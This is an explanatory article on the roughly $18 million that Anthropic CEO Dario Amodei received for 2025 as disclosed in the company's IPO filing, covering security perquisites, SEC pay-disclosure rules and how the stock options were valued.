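# Dario Amodei's $18 million pay for 2025, as disclosed in Anthropic's IPO filing

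## What Reuters reported and what the public filing confirmed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received about $18 million in compensation for 2025, mostly in stock and stock options. Reuters first reported this on October 6, 2026, after seeing a prospectus that Anthropic had not yet published. The Utah outlet KSL ran the story as *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. Reuters described his pay as mid-range for heads of large technology companies, above that of the chiefs of Alphabet and Amazon and below that of the chiefs of Oracle and Nvidia. The filing that Anthropic made public on October 26 lists the exact figure as $17,958,298.

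Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before he started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI, according to Contrary Research. Other OpenAI staff left with them. Fortune (2026) put the value of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $183 billion in December 2025, and O'Brien (2026), of the Associated Press, put it at $965 billion the following June. The $18 million is therefore his pay for a year when the company was worth a small fraction of what investors paid for it at its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public.

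Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company can list its shares on an exchange, and its legal form doesn't cap executive pay.

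### The confidential draft and the public S-1

A company in the United States can generally keep its executives' pay private until it wants to sell shares to the public. It must then register the shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The prospectus in that form must disclose the pay of the company's top executives, along with its accounts and risks, so that investors know what the executives are paid before buying part of the company.

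The SEC requires a single total for each named executive's pay for the year, made up of salary, bonus, equity awards and other compensation. The total counts equity at its estimated value on the grant date. Saying that Amodei "made" $18 million is therefore a little imprecise, because he did not receive that amount in cash.

The company can first submit the S-1 as a confidential draft. SEC staff send comments and the company revises the draft, all without investors or competitors seeing it. The company can then drop the plan without making its accounts public. If it goes ahead, it must file publicly at least 15 days before the roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to investors.

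On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft IPO filing. The notice was a few sentences long and gave no share count or price. Anthropic described going public only as an option it now had.

Reuters almost certainly saw a later version of the prospectus than the one first submitted. It reported from the prospectus that Dario and Daniela Amodei each received a raise to $1.4 million in July, after the first submission. Companies commonly send the SEC several revised drafts, and Reuters most likely saw one of these.

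From that draft, Reuters could report the 2025 pay totals for both Amodeis ($16.4 million for Daniela) and that stock and option awards made up most of each. It also had a figure of $720,250 for the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, and knew that the board had promised the siblings more equity in 2026. The draft did not state how much of Anthropic the founders owned, so Reuters could write only that their holdings might be worth billions of dollars. Those holdings accounted for far more of the wealth Amodei had gained from the job than his 2025 pay did.

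Anthropic declined to comment on the pay figures. When asked about the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, a spokesperson pointed to an essay by Amodei on the obligations of the wealthy. Other outlets picked up the story within hours but added no second source. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*, credited Reuters for the figure and noted that the filing was still private. The public could not check the figure for almost three weeks.

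The public S-1 of October 26 confirmed Reuters's reporting on pay. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports a 2025 salary of $654,167 for each Amodei, stock and options that Anthropic valued at about $13 million, and the same July raise. The filing also supplied the missing ownership figures. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about 240 million shares for each of the seven co-founders.

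In its October 6 story, Reuters also reported, citing the prospectus, that the IPO could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic left the price range blank in the public S-1, so the filing did not confirm that figure. On November 10, Anthropic set the range at $70 to $78 a share. The top of that range valued the company at $1.4 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. Anthropic opened its roadshow the same day, 15 days after the public filing.

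Anthropic amended the S-1 at least twice before the sale, and there is no sign that it changed a pay figure either time. Amendment No. 1, filed on November 2, updated the accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists the additions as third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, against $1,382 million a year earlier, an operating loss of $567 million, about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, and new wording on the company's safety policy. Amendment No. 2, filed on November 10, contained the price range and the number of shares on offer. Because 2025 had ended ten months earlier, Anthropic would have had to revise that year's pay figures only if the October version contained a mistake.

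### Options, restricted stock units and fully diluted shares

Most of Amodei's pay was equity, and the terms for equity pay are easiest to learn from a small example. A hypothetical company has 900 shares, each worth $10. It hires an engineer at a cash salary of $100,000 and also grants her 40 stock options and 60 restricted stock units (RSUs).

A **stock option** is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets on the day of the grant, here $10. An **RSU** is a promise to give the engineer a share for free once she meets certain conditions. An award **vests** when she has met its conditions and becomes entitled to it. If a quarter of her awards vest for each year she stays, she has 10 vested options and 15 vested RSUs after one year. If she quits that day, she loses the other 75 awards.

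Suppose the share price rises to $25. She can use her 10 options to buy shares worth $250 for $100, a gain of $150, and her 15 RSUs become shares worth $375. If the price had fallen to $8, the options would be useless for the time being, because she could buy the same shares for less on the market, but the RSUs would still bring her $120. Unlike options, which reward their holder only if the price rises, RSUs are worth something as long as the shares are.

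Private companies often add another condition to their RSUs, such as an IPO, because employees generally owe income tax when they receive the shares and may have no easy way to sell shares to pay it while the company is private. Gerut reports that RSUs Anthropic granted the Amodeis in 2026 begin to pay out in quarterly installments once the company is public, provided the siblings still work there.

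The engineer's awards also affect how people count the company's shares. The company has 900 shares outstanding, meaning shares that somebody already owns. If every option and RSU became a share, there would be 1,000, the number of **fully diluted shares**. At $25 a share, the company is worth $22,500 on the outstanding count and $25,000 on the fully diluted count, ignoring the $10 she would pay to turn each option into a share. Both valuations are correct, but comparing one company's outstanding figure with another's diluted figure gives a wrong answer.

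### The IPO price and the first weeks of trading

Anthropic priced its IPO on November 18, 2026, at $83 a share, above the range it had marketed. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the offering of 980 million shares raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT.

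The final sums were larger because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing notice, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest. It also sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same $83 a share, to seven companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

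The stock price then changed a lot. The table combines prices from Canelakes with the December close from MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Price per share | Change from the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, IPO price | $83.00 | |
| November 19, opening trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | +7% |
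| November 23, close | $87.64 | +6% |
| December 3, close | $121.04 | +46% |

Between the last two rows, the shares dropped below $83, and they closed below it as late as November 25. They then rose for six sessions in a row, to almost 50% above their lowest close. On the evening of December 3, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on its exchange, on December 21. Funds that track the index will have to buy the stock, but that need not lift the price. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined in July, according to a Reuters report in The Queenslander, *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

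Anthropic shares were worth $83 each at the IPO price and $121.04 on December 3, so any dollar value given for Amodei's equity needs a date.

A valuation of the whole company also depends on which shares are counted. MarketWatch put Anthropic's market value at $1.58 trillion on December 3, about 5% above the $1.5 trillion of November 18, although the share price had risen 46%. The increases differ because the November value, at $83 a share, works out to about 18 billion shares, the fully diluted number, while MarketWatch's works out to about 13 billion, roughly the number outstanding.

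The 18 billion figure is harder to confirm than the 13 billion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post based on Amendment No. 2, lists 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering, plus about 1.8 billion that could come from options and 1.1 billion from RSUs, for a total of just under 16 billion. Using the $78 top of the range, Bot Mutiny valued Anthropic at $1.24 trillion, compared with Nolan's $1.4 trillion.

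Another figure in the S-1 supports the larger count. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave its charitable fund 846.8 million shares, equal to 5% of fully diluted shares on June 30. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares in June, before Anthropic sold another 1.4 billion in November. Part of the gap may come from the RSUs, since the tally in Amendment No. 2 covers only "certain" of them.

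If the fully diluted share count is about 18 billion, Anthropic was worth roughly $2.2 trillion on that basis at the December 3 close, more than the $2 trillion in the original Reuters story. Based on outstanding shares alone, its value was still more than $400 billion below the Reuters figure.

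## What the reported total contains, including security

Amodei's reported total of $17,958,298 comes from the summary compensation table in the prospectus. Public companies must also publish this table every year. The total includes his salary, new equity, and bills that Anthropic paid on his behalf. Security and private flights made up almost 16% of the total. The SEC treats that spending as part of his pay, though many companies regard it as a business expense. In November 2026, the SEC proposed rules under which Anthropic could probably have left it out.

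### How the SEC defines the total

The table follows Item 402 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's code for what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. The SEC's *(Item 402) Executive compensation* covers all pay "awarded to, earned by, or paid to" a company's named executive officers. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) lists these officers as anyone who served as chief executive or chief financial officer during the year, the three highest-paid other executive officers at year-end, and up to two people who would have been among those three if they had still held their posts. Smaller companies, and newly public ones with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, can list fewer people. Anthropic did not tick the box for either group on the cover of its S-1, so the full rule applied.

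An executive officer, for this purpose, is someone who runs a main part of the business or makes policy for the whole company. A title beginning with "chief" does not by itself qualify someone. Gerut reports that Anthropic counts only two of its seven co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, as executive officers. The other five hold titles such as chief compute officer and chief science officer but do not appear in the pay tables, so the public has no 2025 total for any of them.

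For each person on the list, the company adds up salary, bonus, stock awards, option awards, payouts from cash incentive plans, certain gains on pensions and deferred pay, and all other compensation. It normally reports these figures for its three most recent fiscal years, according to Meridian's *Proxy Tabular Disclosure*. A newly public company can start with the latest year, so Anthropic had to report only 2025.

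The columns measure pay in different ways. Salary counts in the year the executive earns it, while equity counts in the year the company grants it, at its full grant-date value, even if it will vest over several years. Benefits such as flights count at what they cost the company, which may be more or less than the executive would have paid.

The pay of Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, shows how the timing of equity grants affects the reported total. KSL reports that he received options on 1.4 million shares when Anthropic hired him in 2024, and that he exercised options worth $385,285 in 2025. His 2025 total of $720,250 includes neither. The grant belongs to 2024, and companies have reported option exercises in a separate table since the SEC's *Executive Compensation and Related Person Disclosure* (2006), the last full overhaul of the pay rules. Rao's total was about 4% of Amodei's,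 but much of that gap may reflect when Anthropic gave each man his equity.

### Amodei's figures for 2025

Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, checked most of the figures below against the public S-1. The amounts for equity and for the last part of other compensation are the remainders after subtracting the known parts.

| Part of the total | Amount | Share of total |
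|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | 3.6% |
| Stock and options | $13,293,490 | 74.0% |
| Other compensation | $4,010,641 | 22.3% |
| *of which personal security* | $2,745,874 | 15.3% |
| *of which private flights* | $97,055 | 0.5% |
| *of which everything else* | $1,167,712 | 6.5% |
| **Reported total** | **$17,958,298** | **100%** |

The three main parts add up to 99.9% because of rounding.

The equity figure agrees with Gerut's $13 million. Dario received all of it, since his total adds up only that way, though Gerut calls the sum "combined", which could suggest that he shared it with his sister. The amount found by subtraction is unlikely to include a small bonus, because KSL reports that Anthropic described its executive pay as a mix of salary, equity awards and other benefits.

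The salary is the only part of the total that Amodei certainly received in cash, before tax. It is probably a little lower than his annual rate of pay at the end of 2025. KSL reports that the July 2026 raise doubled each sibling's salary to $1.4 million, so each was earning $700,000 a year before it. Both received less than that in 2025, so Anthropic most likely raised their salaries partway through that year.

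That leaves $1,167,712, which is more than Amodei's salary, and neither Dina nor Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, explains what it was for. Besides perks, companies use the "other compensation" column for tax reimbursements, retirement contributions and life insurance premiums, among other items, though the last two are normally far too small to total $1.17 million. SEC rules require a footnote that names any large item in the column and gives its amount, so the explanation should be in the S-1, but the press coverage omits it.

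### The gap between Dario and Daniela Amodei

Reuters put Daniela Amodei's total pay at $16.4 million, about $1.56 million below her brother's. Anthropic gave the two the same salary and equity under its policy of equal pay for co-founders, so the difference probably comes from other parts of their reported pay.

Security accounts for most of the difference. Anthropic spent $1,293,629 on protecting her, $1,452,245 less than it spent on him. Neither Lin nor Dina mentions private flights for her, so adding the $97,055 for his flights brings the difference to $1,549,300. Subtracting that from his total leaves $16,408,998, which rounds to the figure Reuters reported.

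The reported figures add up only if the unexplained part of other compensation was about the same for both siblings. Reuters rounded her total to the nearest $100,000, so her unexplained part could have been from about $1.11 million to $1.21 million, compared with his $1.17 million. Reimbursement for tax on their security, for example, is a less likely explanation, because his should have been about twice hers. A benefit of equal value to both siblings fits the figures better, but the figures don't show which benefit it was.

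Without security and flights, each sibling's total comes to about $15.1 million. Anthropic wrote in the S-1, as quoted by Gerut, that each co-founder "is paid equal compensation." For the Amodeis in 2025, this is true only if security doesn't count as compensation, though it can under SEC rules.

### The security program and the threats behind it

Anthropic's $2,745,874 for Dario Amodei works out to about $7,500 a day. Lin reports that the siblings' protection included guards, home surveillance, and private cars with drivers, and that Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The flights were personal trips, which his security program requires him to take by private jet.

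In 2025 a security firm studied the risks to both siblings. Based on that study and growing media attention, the board found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns" connected with their roles and decided that the siblings and their families needed more protection. Dina reports that Anthropic extended security services to Rao in 2026 and has not disclosed the cost.

The known threats, though serious, came after the 2025 spending. In April 2026 a man followed an employee into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. The same month, a man who had applied for a job under a false identity allegedly threatened online to harm employees' children. In June a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. In August a Claude user claimed in a chat to have bought an AR-15 rifle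 and to have Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the police and banned his account. He later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking.

In April a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying an anti-AI text that called for killing the industry's executives and investors and included names and addresses. He pleaded not guilty. Lin also cites Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, which counted seven times as many digital threats against AI executives and data centers in May 2026 as in late February.

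None of these events can explain a security bill from 2025. Anthropic acknowledged threats to employee safety in the S-1 but gave no dates. It also did not disclose its security spending for 2024, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the cost was rising.

A gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. The pay consultancy CAP looked at companies whose fiscal years ended between March and November 2025 to see how boards had responded. CAP's *Prevalence of CEO Personal Security Perquisites Continues to Rise* (2026) reports that security benefits became more common among large companies, broadly in line with the trend before the killing. Anthropic was therefore providing a benefit that a growing number of large companies already provided.

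Anthropic also spent much less than some of these companies. Meta reported about $8.5 million in direct security costs for Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, plus a $14 million annual allowance for additional security for him and his family. Private flights brought the total to $25.1 million, almost nine times the $2.84 million that Anthropic spent on Amodei's security and flights together. The allowance also looks more like ordinary pay than anything in Amodei's program, because it is a fixed sum, while a security firm's bill depends on the work done.

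Spending on personal security can greatly increase a chief executive's reported pay. KSL reports that the $10.9 million total for Alphabet's Sundar Pichai in 2025 included $8.8 million for personal security. Without it, his total would have been about $2.1 million.

### The SEC's test for a perk

A perquisite, the legal term for a perk, is a personal benefit that an executive gets from the company on top of salary and equity. The SEC set out the current two-step test for perquisites in its 2006 release.

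The company first decides whether the benefit is "integrally and directly related" to the executive's duties. If it is, as is clearly the case for an office or a work laptop, it is not a perk and the company leaves its cost out of the table. If it isn't, the company decides whether the benefit has a personal aspect. A benefit that does is a perk, even if the company had a good business reason to provide it, unless the company offers it to all employees on the same terms.

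Suppose a guard spends a day with Amodei. In the afternoon the guard protects him while he gives a speech for Anthropic, and the company can reasonably treat those hours as part of the job. In the evening the guard sits outside Amodei's house. Anthropic has to count the evening hours as a perk, because the SEC's 2006 release gives security at home and on personal trips as examples of perks. If Anthropic applied the test this way, the $2.75 million leaves out the cost of protecting Amodei at work, and the full cost of his security was higher.

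For the same reason, the spending appears in the table despite the board's finding. The finding establishes that Anthropic had a business reason to protect the Amodeis, but a business reason makes no difference at the second step. *Executive Compensation Reminders for Public Companies* (2026), an article in the *Benefits Law Journal*, describes the same general practice of counting security programs as perks even if the company considers them necessary.

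The finding may matter more for tax. Federal tax regulations let an employee exclude some of the cost of employer-provided security, such as a bodyguard who doubles as a driver, from taxable income if there is a "bona fide business-oriented security concern". An independent security study can help establish one. Anthropic had such a study, and its wording closely follows the regulations' phrase, but how the Amodeis' security affected their taxes is not public.

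### Whether a bodyguard is income

Whether company-paid security makes Amodei better off depends on whom one compares him with. Suppose two chief executives earn the same salary, but one receives death threats because of the job and has guards that the company pays for. The guards don't make him better off than his colleague. At best, they make him about as safe as she is without guards. But he is much better off than a third chief executive who receives the same threats and has to pay for his own guards.

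The first comparison seems better for judging how generously a company rewards someone, at least when the threats come from the job. That suggests $15.1 million is a fairer measure of what Amodei gained in 2025 than $18 million. The security spending still counts toward what he cost shareholders, because Anthropic paid for the guards whether or not he enjoyed having them.

Companies have mostly argued that security serves a business purpose. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, describes security as one of the points on which participants in the SEC's June 2025 roundtable on pay disclosure agreed most. Panelists in all three sessions argued that company-required security has a legitimate business purpose, and that counting it as a perk may discourage boards from providing protection an executive needs. A board that worries about headlines has reason to hesitate before adding millions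 of dollars to the chief executive's reported pay.

According to one letter the SEC received in 2026, its writers had repeatedly seen companies reduce coverage under this pressure. That may well happen in individual cases, but CAP's figures show that security benefits spread among large companies while the rule was in force, so the deterrent can't be very strong overall.

The lawyer Peter Chan, quoted in Fortune (2025), found it hard to see why a separate figure for travel or security would matter to investors. He argued that once a board has approved such spending as a business expense, the financial statements already include it in a larger sum. Anthropic's $2.75 million security bill is too small to change how anyone would value the company, which had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But it is also too small for anyone to find in the company's total expenses,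 so reporting it only there would not have usefully disclosed it.

The best reason to keep counting security as pay is that it is hard to separate from comfort. Amodei's private flights are a small example. A security program may have good reason to require a private jet for a family holiday, but the flight is also more convenient for the passengers. CAP found that personal use of company aircraft remains a common benefit for chief executives and that companies frequently link it to security. If a security study were enough to take a benefit out of the pay table, boards would have an incentive to commission studies that recommend such benefits.

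Reporting the cost of security separately largely settles the dispute in practice, because a reader who doesn't count guards as pay can subtract $2,745,874 from Amodei's total. This is possible only because Anthropic had to publish the figure.

### The SEC's proposal of November 2026

The SEC did not change its treatment of security in 2025, although participants at that year's roundtable asked it to. The National Law Review reports support among them for judging each benefit on its own facts instead of presuming that certain items are perks. Some of the letters to the SEC went further and suggested looking at a benefit's main purpose or deferring to a company's independent directors. Under either test, the cost of Amodei's guards would probably not count as a perk.

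The SEC took comments until July 20, 2026, on one plan, described in Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposal Would Significantly Reduce Executive Pay Disclosure* (2026). The White House received a draft of a separate, broader rewrite of Item 402 on August 26, according to Ho's *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures* (2026). The SEC (2026) published the broader proposal on November 13, five days before Anthropic priced its IPO.

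Three of the changes affect how companies report security. Companies would have more freedom to decide whether a benefit is a perk, as long as the decision is reasonable and in good faith. They would have to report an executive's perks only if those perks came to at least $150,000 in a year, up from $10,000 now. And they could stop valuing perks at their extra cost to the company. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) lists the value for income tax purposes as one permitted alternative. That value could be much lower for security that the tax rules partly exempt.

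Amodei's security cost about 18 times the higher threshold, so Anthropic would still have had to report it unless it was also free to decide that security was not a perk. The board could have made a reasonable case for that, because it already had an outside study and a formal finding that the security concerns were business-related. His flights, at $97,055, would then have fallen below the threshold by themselves. Unless the unexplained $1.17 million included other perks, Anthropic could have spent the same amount and reported no perks for him.

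The proposal would also replace the single total with three tables: one for what a company granted an executive during the year, one for what the executive earned, and one tracking each equity award from the first table to the second. For 2025, the table of granted pay would have shown about $14 million in salary and equity for Amodei. Any perks would have gone into the table of earned pay, in a column that the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) labels "Miscellaneous Compensation Received". That table would count stock when it vests and options when the executive exercises them.

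Daniela Amodei might not have appeared in the pay tables, because most companies would have to list only their chief executive and chief financial officer. A separate SEC rule on dealings with executives' close relatives might still have required Anthropic to disclose her pay. If it had not, nobody could have worked out that security explains the gap between her pay and Dario's.

Better Markets, a group that lobbies for stricter financial regulation, objects that the plan would let companies decide for themselves whether to report a chief executive's perks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details* (2026) quotes the group's director of securities policy, Benjamin Schiffrin, who argues that shareholders bear the cost of executive pay and should be able to judge it. The objection slightly overstates companies' freedom under the proposal as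 a whole, since they would still have to decide reasonably and in good faith. But it is nearly right about security, where almost any board with a consultant's report could meet that standard.

The proposal is not yet a rule. The public has 60 days to comment after it appears in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster calculates that if the SEC adopted it in 2027, companies that use the calendar year could first apply it in 2028 and would have to in 2029. The 2006 test applies until then, so Anthropic will have to use it to count personal security when it reports its executives' pay for 2026. Those figures should show how much the cost of security rose in the year the threats became public.

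## How the stock and options were valued, and what they became worth

Stock and options made up $13.3 million of Amodei's reported pay for 2025. That figure is their grant-date value, Anthropic's accounting estimate of what the awards were worth on the day it made them, and it doesn't change with the share price. At the IPO price of $83 a share, the awards were worth roughly $230 million, about 17 times as much.

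### How a private company puts a price on its shares

American companies value equity awards under an accounting standard called ASC Topic 718. According to *Accounting for Stock Compensation Under FASB ASC Topic 718* (2021), a guide from the pay consultancy FW Cook, a company generally measures an award's "fair value" at grant if it will settle the award in shares, or at exercise or payout if it will settle in cash. It values restricted stock at the price of the underlying share and options with a pricing model, which also requires a share price.

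Anthropic had no market price to use in 2025 because its shares had no public market before the IPO, as it says on the cover of its S-1. Private companies usually hire an appraiser, who first estimates the value of the whole business. The latest funding round is often the best evidence, along with the prices of similar listed companies and forecasts of cash flow.

The appraiser then divides that value among the different kinds of shares. Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred stock, which may entitle them to get their money back first if someone buys the company cheaply. Employees usually get common stock, which lacks those rights and is worth less. Finally, the appraiser applies a discount because private shares are hard to sell. If investors paid $10 for a preferred share, a common share might be valued at $8 after the division, and at $6.80 after a 15% discount.

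A low appraisal reduces the expense a company reports for stock pay and lets employees buy shares at a lower exercise price. But under Section 409A of the tax code, an employee can owe an extra 20% tax on options with an exercise price below the share's market value at the time of the grant. An independent appraisal less than a year old generally protects against this, unless something important has happened since. SEC staff also compare the share values used for a company's recent grants with its expected IPO price, and can ask the company to justify a large gap.

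These checks make a figure that is far too low unlikely, but an appraisal is still less reliable than a market price. It can be several months old on the day of a grant, and Anthropic's value changed a lot within a few months in 2025.

### How a pricing model values an option

An option's exercise price usually equals the share price on the day of the grant, so exercising it immediately would gain the holder nothing. The option is still valuable because the holder has years in which the shares may rise, and can leave it unused if they fall.

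The usual way to put a number on this is the Black-Scholes formula:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the value of the option, S the share price and K the exercise price. T is the number of years the company expects the holder to wait before exercising, r is the interest rate on safe government debt for that period, and σ (sigma) is the shares' volatility, or how much their price tends to swing in a year. N is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, the first term is today's value of the shares the holder may receive, and the second is today's value of what she may have to pay for them. This version assumes the company pays no dividends.

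The hypothetical engineer from earlier received 40 options and 60 RSUs when her company's shares were worth $10 each. If the company expects her to hold the options for six years, the interest rate is 4% and volatility is 60%, the formula gives a value of $5.92 per option, or 59% of the share price. Her options have a grant-date value of about $237 and her RSUs $600, for a total of about $837.

Volatility is the hardest input for a private company to estimate, because its shares have no daily price. Private companies usually use the volatility of similar listed companies instead. Each of the engineer's options would be worth $4.52 at 40% volatility and $7.11 at 80%. Two honest accountants could therefore report noticeably different pay for the same option grant, though they would have much less room to disagree about the RSUs.

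### Why the value stays fixed in the pay table

The SEC's pay disclosure rules use figures from a company's accounts. Item 402, in the copy on LegalFix, defines the "grant date" as the date the company uses for its financial statements. For an award settled in shares, the company normally records the grant-date value as an expense spread over the vesting period and doesn't adjust it for later changes in the share price. The pay table shows the whole value in the year of the grant and isn't updated afterward.

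The SEC's 2006 overhaul required companies to report the full grant-date value of awards, but the SEC changed the rule that December, acknowledging that some commenters disliked the approach. For about three years, companies instead reported the expense they had recorded for each executive's awards during the year. The SEC restored the full value in a December 2009 rule, which vLex reproduces.

The method used from 2006 to 2009 could have made Amodei's pay look much smaller. If he had received $13.3 million of equity on July 1, 2025, vesting evenly over four years, the 2025 table would have shown only about $1.7 million of it. The rest would have appeared in later years, mixed with expenses from other grants. Reporting the full value at once shows more clearly what the board decided to give him in 2025, but it also makes his pay look larger in a year with a big grant and smaller in a year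 without one.

A good argument for never updating the figure is that a later rise in the share price is an investment return, not pay. If Anthropic had paid Amodei $13.3 million in cash and he had spent it all on Anthropic shares, nobody would add the gain from a later 17-fold rise to his 2025 salary. When the board decides how much equity to grant, it can't control what the market will pay for that equity a year later.

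The comparison is imperfect because most people couldn't have made that investment. Anthropic was private, and demand for its shares was strong. The grant-date value may not fully capture the advantage of getting shares at an appraised price. Amodei also took on less risk than a cash buyer because he hadn't put in his own money. But unlike a cash buyer, he could lose unvested awards by leaving.

Item 402 requires companies to value awards with performance conditions according to the outcome that was probable at the grant date, and accountants generally don't treat an IPO as probable until it happens. A company can therefore report little or nothing for an award that depends on an IPO. If some of Amodei's 2025 stock had an IPO condition, the $13.3 million could leave out part of its value. The press coverage does not describe the conditions on those awards.

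### What the 2025 awards were worth at the IPO

Gerut estimated that the 2025 stock and options would be worth about $330 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion. Restating her estimate at the IPO price requires the share price she assumed. Lichtenberg, also writing for Fortune, used the fully diluted count of about 16.9 billion shares on June 30, 2026, which includes the shares Amazon would get by converting its loans to Anthropic into stock. At that count, a $2 trillion valuation works out to about $118 a share.

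At $118 a share, $330 million corresponds to about 2.8 million options and shares. Multiplying that number by $83 gives **an estimate of about $232 million**. Its accuracy depends on Gerut's rounded figure and the assumed share count.

| Share price assumed | Estimated value of the 2025 awards |
|---|---|
| Grant date, as Anthropic reported it | $13.3 million |
| $58.90, funding round of spring 2026 | $165 million |
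| $83.00, IPO price | $232 million |
| $118, a $2 trillion valuation on 16.9 billion shares | $330 million |
| $121.04, close on December 3, 2026 | $338 million |

Scaling the $330 million by the company's valuation gives too high a figure. The IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion is three-quarters of $2 trillion, and three-quarters of $330 million is about $248 million. But the $1.5 trillion includes the new shares that Anthropic sold in November. The cash from those sales raised the company's value without giving Amodei any more shares.

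None of the estimates in the table appears to subtract the **exercise price**, the amount Amodei must pay to turn an option into a share. Gerut does not explain her method, but she reports about $505 million for the 2026 awards. At $118 each, the options and RSUs she lists for that year come to roughly $510 million with nothing subtracted, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding in her share counts. She probably treated the 2025 options the same way.

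Subtracting the exercise price would lower the result, though not by much. If all 2.8 million awards had been options with an exercise price of $11, exercising them would have cost about $31 million and left a gain of about $200 million at the IPO price. The $11 figure is roughly the price per share at Anthropic's $183 billion valuation, assuming the company already had 16.9 billion shares. Since some of the awards were stock, which costs nothing to receive, the actual reduction was probably smaller.

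Gerut's estimate could include awards from other years, which would be a more serious problem. Each co-founder had 2,185,400 options ready to exercise in the fall of 2026 and 639,500 RSUs due to vest by late November, or 2.82 million in all. At $118 each, those would be worth $334 million, very close to her figure for the 2025 awards. This may be a coincidence, but if she used those holdings to represent the 2025 grants, the $232 million would be wrong too. Knowing how many awards Anthropic granted in 2025 would settle the question.

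### The date of the awards

SEC rules require a table giving the date, exercise price and value of each grant made during the year. The coverage by Fortune, Reuters and The Next Web gives neither a date nor an exercise price for the 2025 awards. The date matters because investors' valuation of Anthropic roughly tripled during the year, from $61.5 billion in a March funding round to $183 billion in another in September.

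The awards were valued at an average of about $4.76 each ($13.3 million divided by 2.8 million awards). Dividing Anthropic's valuation by 16.9 billion shares gives $3.64 a share in March and $10.83 in September. Both per-share figures are probably too low, because Anthropic had fewer shares then.

If the awards were granted after September, the shares would have to have been appraised at a steep discount for the average award to be worth $4.76. If half the awards were options worth 60% of a share, the average award would be worth 80% of a share, and the appraised share price would be about $5.95, which is 45% below the September figure. Appraisers sometimes apply discounts that large, but an earlier grant date seems more likely. This is weak evidence because it all depends on Gerut's estimate.

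Whatever the date, most of the gap between $13.3 million and $232 million comes from the rise in Anthropic's value. A rise from $183 billion to $1.5 trillion is an eightfold increase, which alone would turn $13.3 million into about $109 million. A rise from $61.5 billion is a 24-fold increase. The share price rose more slowly than the company's value because Anthropic sold new shares. The gap also widened because the discount on common stock disappeared when the shares began trading, and because the options gained proportionally more than the shares.

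The engineer's options show the last effect. When her company's shares rise from $10 to $25, her RSUs are worth 2.5 times their original value. Exercising an option brings a gain of $15, also about 2.5 times its grant-date value of $5.92. If the shares rise to $100, the RSUs are worth 10 times their original value, and the gain on each option is more than 15 times its grant-date value.

### Four ways to measure the engineer's equity pay

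A company can report several defensible numbers for the same awards. Suppose the engineer's shares rise from $10 to $25 by the end of her first year, a quarter of her awards vest that day, and she exercises none of her options. Apart from her salary, her pay for the year looks like this:

| Measure | What it counts | First-year result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-date value | All new awards, at their value on the day of the grant | $837 |
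| Value at vesting | The quarter that vested, less the exercise price of the options | $525 |
| Gain on exercise or sale | Only options she exercised or shares she sold | $0 |
| Compensation actually paid | All new awards, at their value at year-end or vesting | $2,249 |

The last line uses Black-Scholes again, with five years left on the options and the other assumptions unchanged.

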